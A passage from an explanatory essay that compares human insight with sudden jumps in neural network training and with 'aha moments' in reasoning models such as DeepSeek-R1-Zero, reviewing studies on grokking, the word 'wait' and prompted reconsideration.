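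In the slowest runs, this signal appeared before 10% of the wait had passed. A warning this early gives little idea of when the jump will happen. According to *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), such measurements also failed to predict which arithmetic tasks the network would eventually learn. However, Xu's interventions suggest that the signal is related to the cause of the jump. Strengthening the effect made the jump come about 32% sooner on one task and 50% sooner on the other, and suppressing the associated weight changes delayed or prevented it.

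### Looking for growing fluctuations

The bifurcation account of human insight predicts that variability grows before a jump. Some researchers have looked for this growth in networks by comparing many training runs.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, trained transformers on modular addition with 50 seeds per condition and measured how far each network's internal activity was concentrated in a few patterns. This concentration varied most between runs when the networks trained on about 40% of all possible sums, and the peak in variation got higher as the modulus increased. Physicists look for the same behaviour when they test for a real phase transition. But the experiment varied the share of sums used for training and measured the networks at the end of each run, so the results are evidence of a threshold in the amount of data. They don't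 show whether a network becomes unstable just before it jumps.

Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, did follow variability over training. They describe training as a series of mergers in which parts of a network come to behave alike, each marked by a peak in the variation between runs. Their own formula suggests why such a peak is weak evidence of instability. Suppose each merger doubles the size of the largest merged group, and a fraction w of the runs have already merged. Then

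relative variance = w(1 − w) / (1 + w)²

This quantity is zero when no runs have merged, peaks at one eighth when a third of them have, and returns to zero when all have. Runs that jump at different times therefore produce a peak even if no individual run fluctuates more before its jump.

Critical slowing down is a property of a single system, so the best test would use a single run. Researchers could copy a network at several points during the plateau, disturb its weights slightly and measure how long the disturbance lasts. Neither study did this.

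### What each account predicts

The competing explanations of sudden jumps make different predictions about the plateau:

| Explanation | What should happen during the plateau |
|---|---|
| Bifurcation | Fluctuations grow, and the network takes longer to recover from a disturbance |
| Last component skill | Separate tests show the parts improving or arriving one by one |
| Product of small weights | The weights grow exponentially or faster from a tiny start |
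| Choice of measure | The probability of a correct answer rises smoothly |

The choice of measure can't explain the plateau in Gopalani and Hu's experiments, because the loss itself plateaus. The choice of measure is still a good explanation where repeated sampling shows steady gains, as in Hu and colleagues' film-naming task.

The partial solutions and Howe's previous-token head both fit the component account to some extent. With the partial solutions, the model masters one part of the task while failing at the rest. Sparse parity fits less well, because the weights on the relevant bits grow together and a test of the network's answers would not reveal any one of them improving.

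Multiplied weights explain sparse parity much better. The product of two equal weights grows exponentially at first, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. With more than two weights, the product grows faster than exponentially and the line bends upwards. A small push towards the solution should also persist and make the jump happen earlier. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives a similar account of copying. In its simplified model, the loss stays flat while two attention strengths are near zero, then drops steeply once both are around one.

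A bifurcation would require something that holds the network in its old state and then weakens. The results on sparse parity and attention can be explained without this, and the studies of variability haven't tested it directly. More than one account may apply to the same jump, because a network can acquire parts in sequence while each part depends on weights that are multiplied together.

### Hidden change in people and networks

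People and networks can both change before an observer sees any improvement. In the gear puzzle, people's accuracy stayed flat while the entropy of their eye movements rose and fell, and mathematicians' shifts of attention became less predictable (higher surprisal) before they said "aha". Entropy and surprisal can rise whether or not a person is getting closer to a solution, whereas a network that puts more weight on the right bits, or more attention on the right inputs, is making progress towards a particular one.

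The closest parallel to the mathematicians' less predictable behaviour is that Gopalani and Hu's model stopped repeating itself as its attention improved, before the loss dropped. The cause is probably different, however. The model's outputs became more varied because it had begun to treat different positions differently. Those outputs did not affect what it learned next, because the training examples supplied the correct answers, whereas a mathematician may get the idea by looking from one part of the board to another.

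## Whether learning a skill resembles solving a single problem

One objection is that a jump in training is the wrong kind of event to compare with insight, however sudden it is and however much it reorganises the network. Someone who solves the eight-coin problem has solved one puzzle, often within minutes of starting it. A Pythia model that suddenly becomes able to copy repeated lists has gained a lasting skill, after training adjusted its parameters over a huge amount of text. Before the jump, the model was not working on one particular list, and it did not reach an impasse.

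One reply is that people also discover strategies over many trials, as they did with the parity rule for gears and the colour of the dots, and that these discoveries left them with a lasting rule instead of the answer to one puzzle. If these discoveries count as insights, training jumps can't be ruled out just because they take many examples and produce a skill. But a person can discover the parity rule while looking at a particular row of gears and use it on that row, whereas a network in training changes only after it has given its answer.

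A change of approach partway through a single answer, such as those developers have called "Aha!" moments, resembles solving one problem more closely than learning a skill does.

### The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers in the required format without showing it any examples of good reasoning. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

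During training, an intermediate version of the model tried to find the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x

The model squared both sides, rearranged, squared again and reached an equation containing x⁴. Then it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back to the beginning.

The published excerpt doesn't show a new way of seeing the problem. After the "aha moment", the model squares both sides as before and considers squaring them again before the excerpt ends. It could have restructured the problem by solving for a instead, because the equation is of the fourth degree in x but only quadratic in a. This gives a = x² + x + 1 or a = x² − x. The first is an ordinary quadratic equation in x, and the second leads to no valid solution.

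DeepSeek also used "aha moment" for a sudden increase, during training, in how often the model used the word "wait". It took this as a clear sign that the model was developing new ways of reasoning by itself. But when the researchers counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", the total rose gradually to between five and seven times its initial level. Only "wait" rose suddenly. It was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

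At about step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in accuracy and answer length to this change. The change may also have caused some of the spike in the word "wait". If so, the spike would be a poor match for insight, which comes without an outside cue.

### Where the word "wait" comes from

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested whether reinforcement learning had created this self-reflection. They gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had used as the starting point for R1-Zero. It already produced a fair number of self-reflections, including "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." in an answer about Pascal's triangle. Nearly all the other base models they tested did something similar. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) concludes that reflection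 alone can't define an "aha moment".

R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its answers with reflection weren't reliably more accurate than those without. Liu and colleagues collected 100 answers to each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once, and compared those with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate.

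They also found that answers may grow longer without the model reasoning any better. The training method divides the reward or penalty for an answer by the answer's length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. This can encourage longer wrong answers.

More recent evidence suggests that models mostly pick up "wait" from their training text. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 18 cases in which reinforcement learning started from base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained almost absent in 17 of the 18 cases. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it used the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

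By contrast, 13 of 14 models began using "wait" after training on written-out reasoning. In the openly documented model OLMo-3, use of the word rose from 0.04 to about 4 times per thousand tokens during a training stage that included such text. Reinforcement learning later raised this to nearly 13.

A word like "wait" can still have a function. Kou and colleagues inserted an arithmetic error into a correct solution and checked whether the model wrote "wait" or a similar word within the next two sentences. In OLMo-3, reinforcement learning made these words a better signal of real errors, but it also made the model more likely to use them overall. Noticing an error is useful, but a person can notice one without having an insight.

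### A million answers, with and without a change of approach

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro looked for changes of approach throughout training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, separately on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and sliding-block puzzles. They tested it every 50 steps, collecting eight answers to each problem at each of four levels of randomness. They also trained two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics.

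Their definition of an "aha" event has three parts, and applies to a particular problem at a particular checkpoint:

1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model almost always failed the problem.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, it rarely changed its approach while answering.
3. At this checkpoint, answers with a change of approach are right more often than its answers overall.

This definition is sensible because it connects the two time scales. It requires a problem that the model had failed to solve throughout training, and a change within an answer that is associated with success. Such events were very rare. In mathematics at the most random setting, only 92 of 16,000 combinations of problem and checkpoint met even a lenient version of the definition.

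Changes of approach in general were more common. An answer counted as having one if it contained a cue such as "wait" or "hold on" and another model, GPT-4o, judged that the plan had really changed. These are the results by task, including two models that the researchers tested but did not train:

| Model and task | Answers with a change | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
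| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion), crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion), mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion), sliding blocks | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

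The paper's headline comparison for the smallest model, 2.6% accuracy when it changed approach and 16.4% when it didn't, is misleading because about 83% of the answers with a change came from the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without one. The separate results for each task are more informative. In mathematics, every model was less accurate when it changed approach. In crosswords, changes of approach were associated with higher accuracy, but the difference was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers allowed for differences between clues.

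The same adjustment reduced the gap in mathematics from 18 points to about 8, so much of the original gap came from models changing their approach more often on hard problems. The remaining 8 points don't show that changing approach did harm either, because a model has more reason to reconsider when its answer is already going wrong.

Changes of approach became neither more frequent nor reliably helpful as training went on. But the models learned little. The smallest improved from 31% to 35% in mathematics and hardly at all on sliding blocks, whereas R1-Zero's competition score rose fivefold. So these runs can't show what happens to changes of approach when reinforcement learning greatly improves a model.

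### Telling a model to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also prompted reconsideration themselves. After the model had answered, they asked it again and added, "Wait, we need to reconsider." The smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 percentage points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. The benefit was greater when the model had been uncertain, meaning that it had spread its probability over many possible next tokens.

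This did not work for every model. In smaller tests on mathematics, accuracy rose by 6.0 points for the larger Qwen model but fell by 4.2 points for Llama. The second attempt also gave the model more room to work, which may account for some of the gain. Because the researchers prompted the model to reconsider, the improvement is more like a student checking their work at a teacher's request than a spontaneous insight.

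The experiments' instructions for mathematics allowed the models only 750 tokens per answer. DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, scored about 54% on MATH-500 under these conditions, compared with 97.3% in DeepSeek's own tests, which allowed 32,768 tokens. With so few tokens, a model may have to stop before a new approach leads to a solution. The detection method could also miss changes of approach made without a cue word. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human judges on 18 of 20 test examples, but the human judges agreed with one another only about 70% of the time.

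### Newer models and picture puzzles

Stronger models give a somewhat different result. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on 400 rebus puzzles. Such puzzles represent a word or phrase through pictures, letter arrangement, or words that sound alike, and psychologists have also used them to study insight.

The researchers divided each model's visible reasoning into steps and recorded its current answer, the clues it had used and whether they fitted together. In all eleven models, the final answer was more accurate than the first answer considered, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max improved from 50.0% to 58.4%. It corrected 22.8% of its initial errors and changed 5.9% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones.

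This doesn't contradict the lower accuracy that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found, because the two studies made different comparisons. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy problems right without reconsidering, and reconsiders only on hard problems, where doing so raises its accuracy from 20% to 30%. Its reconsidered answers are then right 30% of the time and its other answers 90%, even though reconsidering helped. Comparing the first and last answers within the same attempt keeps the difficulty of the problem constant.

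Models also often found a better interpretation and then dropped it. The share they dropped ranged from 7.7% to 60.2%. People, by contrast, usually stop searching once they reach a solution by insight.

Guo and colleagues found something closer to an impasse in two Qwen models. They selected cases in which a model had flagged a conflict in its reasoning but still favoured a wrong answer, then deleted the earlier reasoning while keeping the puzzle and a note of the conflict. Qwen 3.8 Max kept the wrong answer 48% of the time with its reasoning intact, but only 9% of the time with it deleted. The earlier reasoning had been holding the model to the wrong answer, much as the assumption that coins must lie flat holds people back. But deleting it raised the share of correct answers only from 11% to 16%, so abandoning the wrong answer rarely led to the correct one.

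Giving the three tested models a description of what was in the picture raised their accuracy by 10 to 16 points. Adding a hint about how to interpret the picture changed accuracy by only +5, +1 and −2 points. Many of the failures therefore seem to have come from misreading the picture rather than from failing to think of it in a new way.

These results come from one kind of puzzle, and language models did much of the labelling. Some of the visible reasoning was very short, averaging about 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol. Guo and colleagues stress that such text can't show whether a model had an "aha" moment internally, and that a model might have one without writing any sign of it.

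### A new mechanism or a problem-solving episode

A jump in training can include restructuring, as the formation of induction heads shows, but it has no episode in which the learner works on a problem, gets stuck and finds a way through. Such an episode does occur when a model changes its approach partway through an answer, but the evidence that this involves restructuring is weak. It is possible in principle, because the model's internal activity changes with every token it writes, even though its parameters stay fixed, so it could represent a puzzle differently by the end of an answer.

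*Reasoning Theater* (2026) looked for a connection between models' internal activity and visible reconsideration. It used a probe, a small program that estimates from a model's internal activity which answer the model currently favours. On MMLU questions, models were about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence. On a harder set of science questions, there was no significant link. Even the positive result concerns which answer the model favours, and that can change without a new way of thinking about the problem.

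Patching could provide a better test. Researchers could take an answer in which the model changes its approach and succeeds, record its internal activity just after the change, and insert that activity into a new attempt that is heading for failure. If the model then solved the problem by the new method, without seeing the text that had led to it, the change would involve more than wording. Researchers would have to check that the inserted activity didn't just contain the final answer, perhaps by changing the numbers in the problem.

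Solving a problem and learning a skill also differ in what remains afterwards. A person who has solved the coin problem usually remembers the solution, but a model that finds a new approach in one conversation has the same parameters in the next, so it starts again unless it has a record of its reasoning. Reinforcement learning can turn a solution into a skill, because rewarding a successful answer makes the approach that produced it more likely in future. If a model repeatedly failed a problem, found a new approach during one answer and kept using it after training on that answer, it would have both solved the problem and learned a lasting skill.
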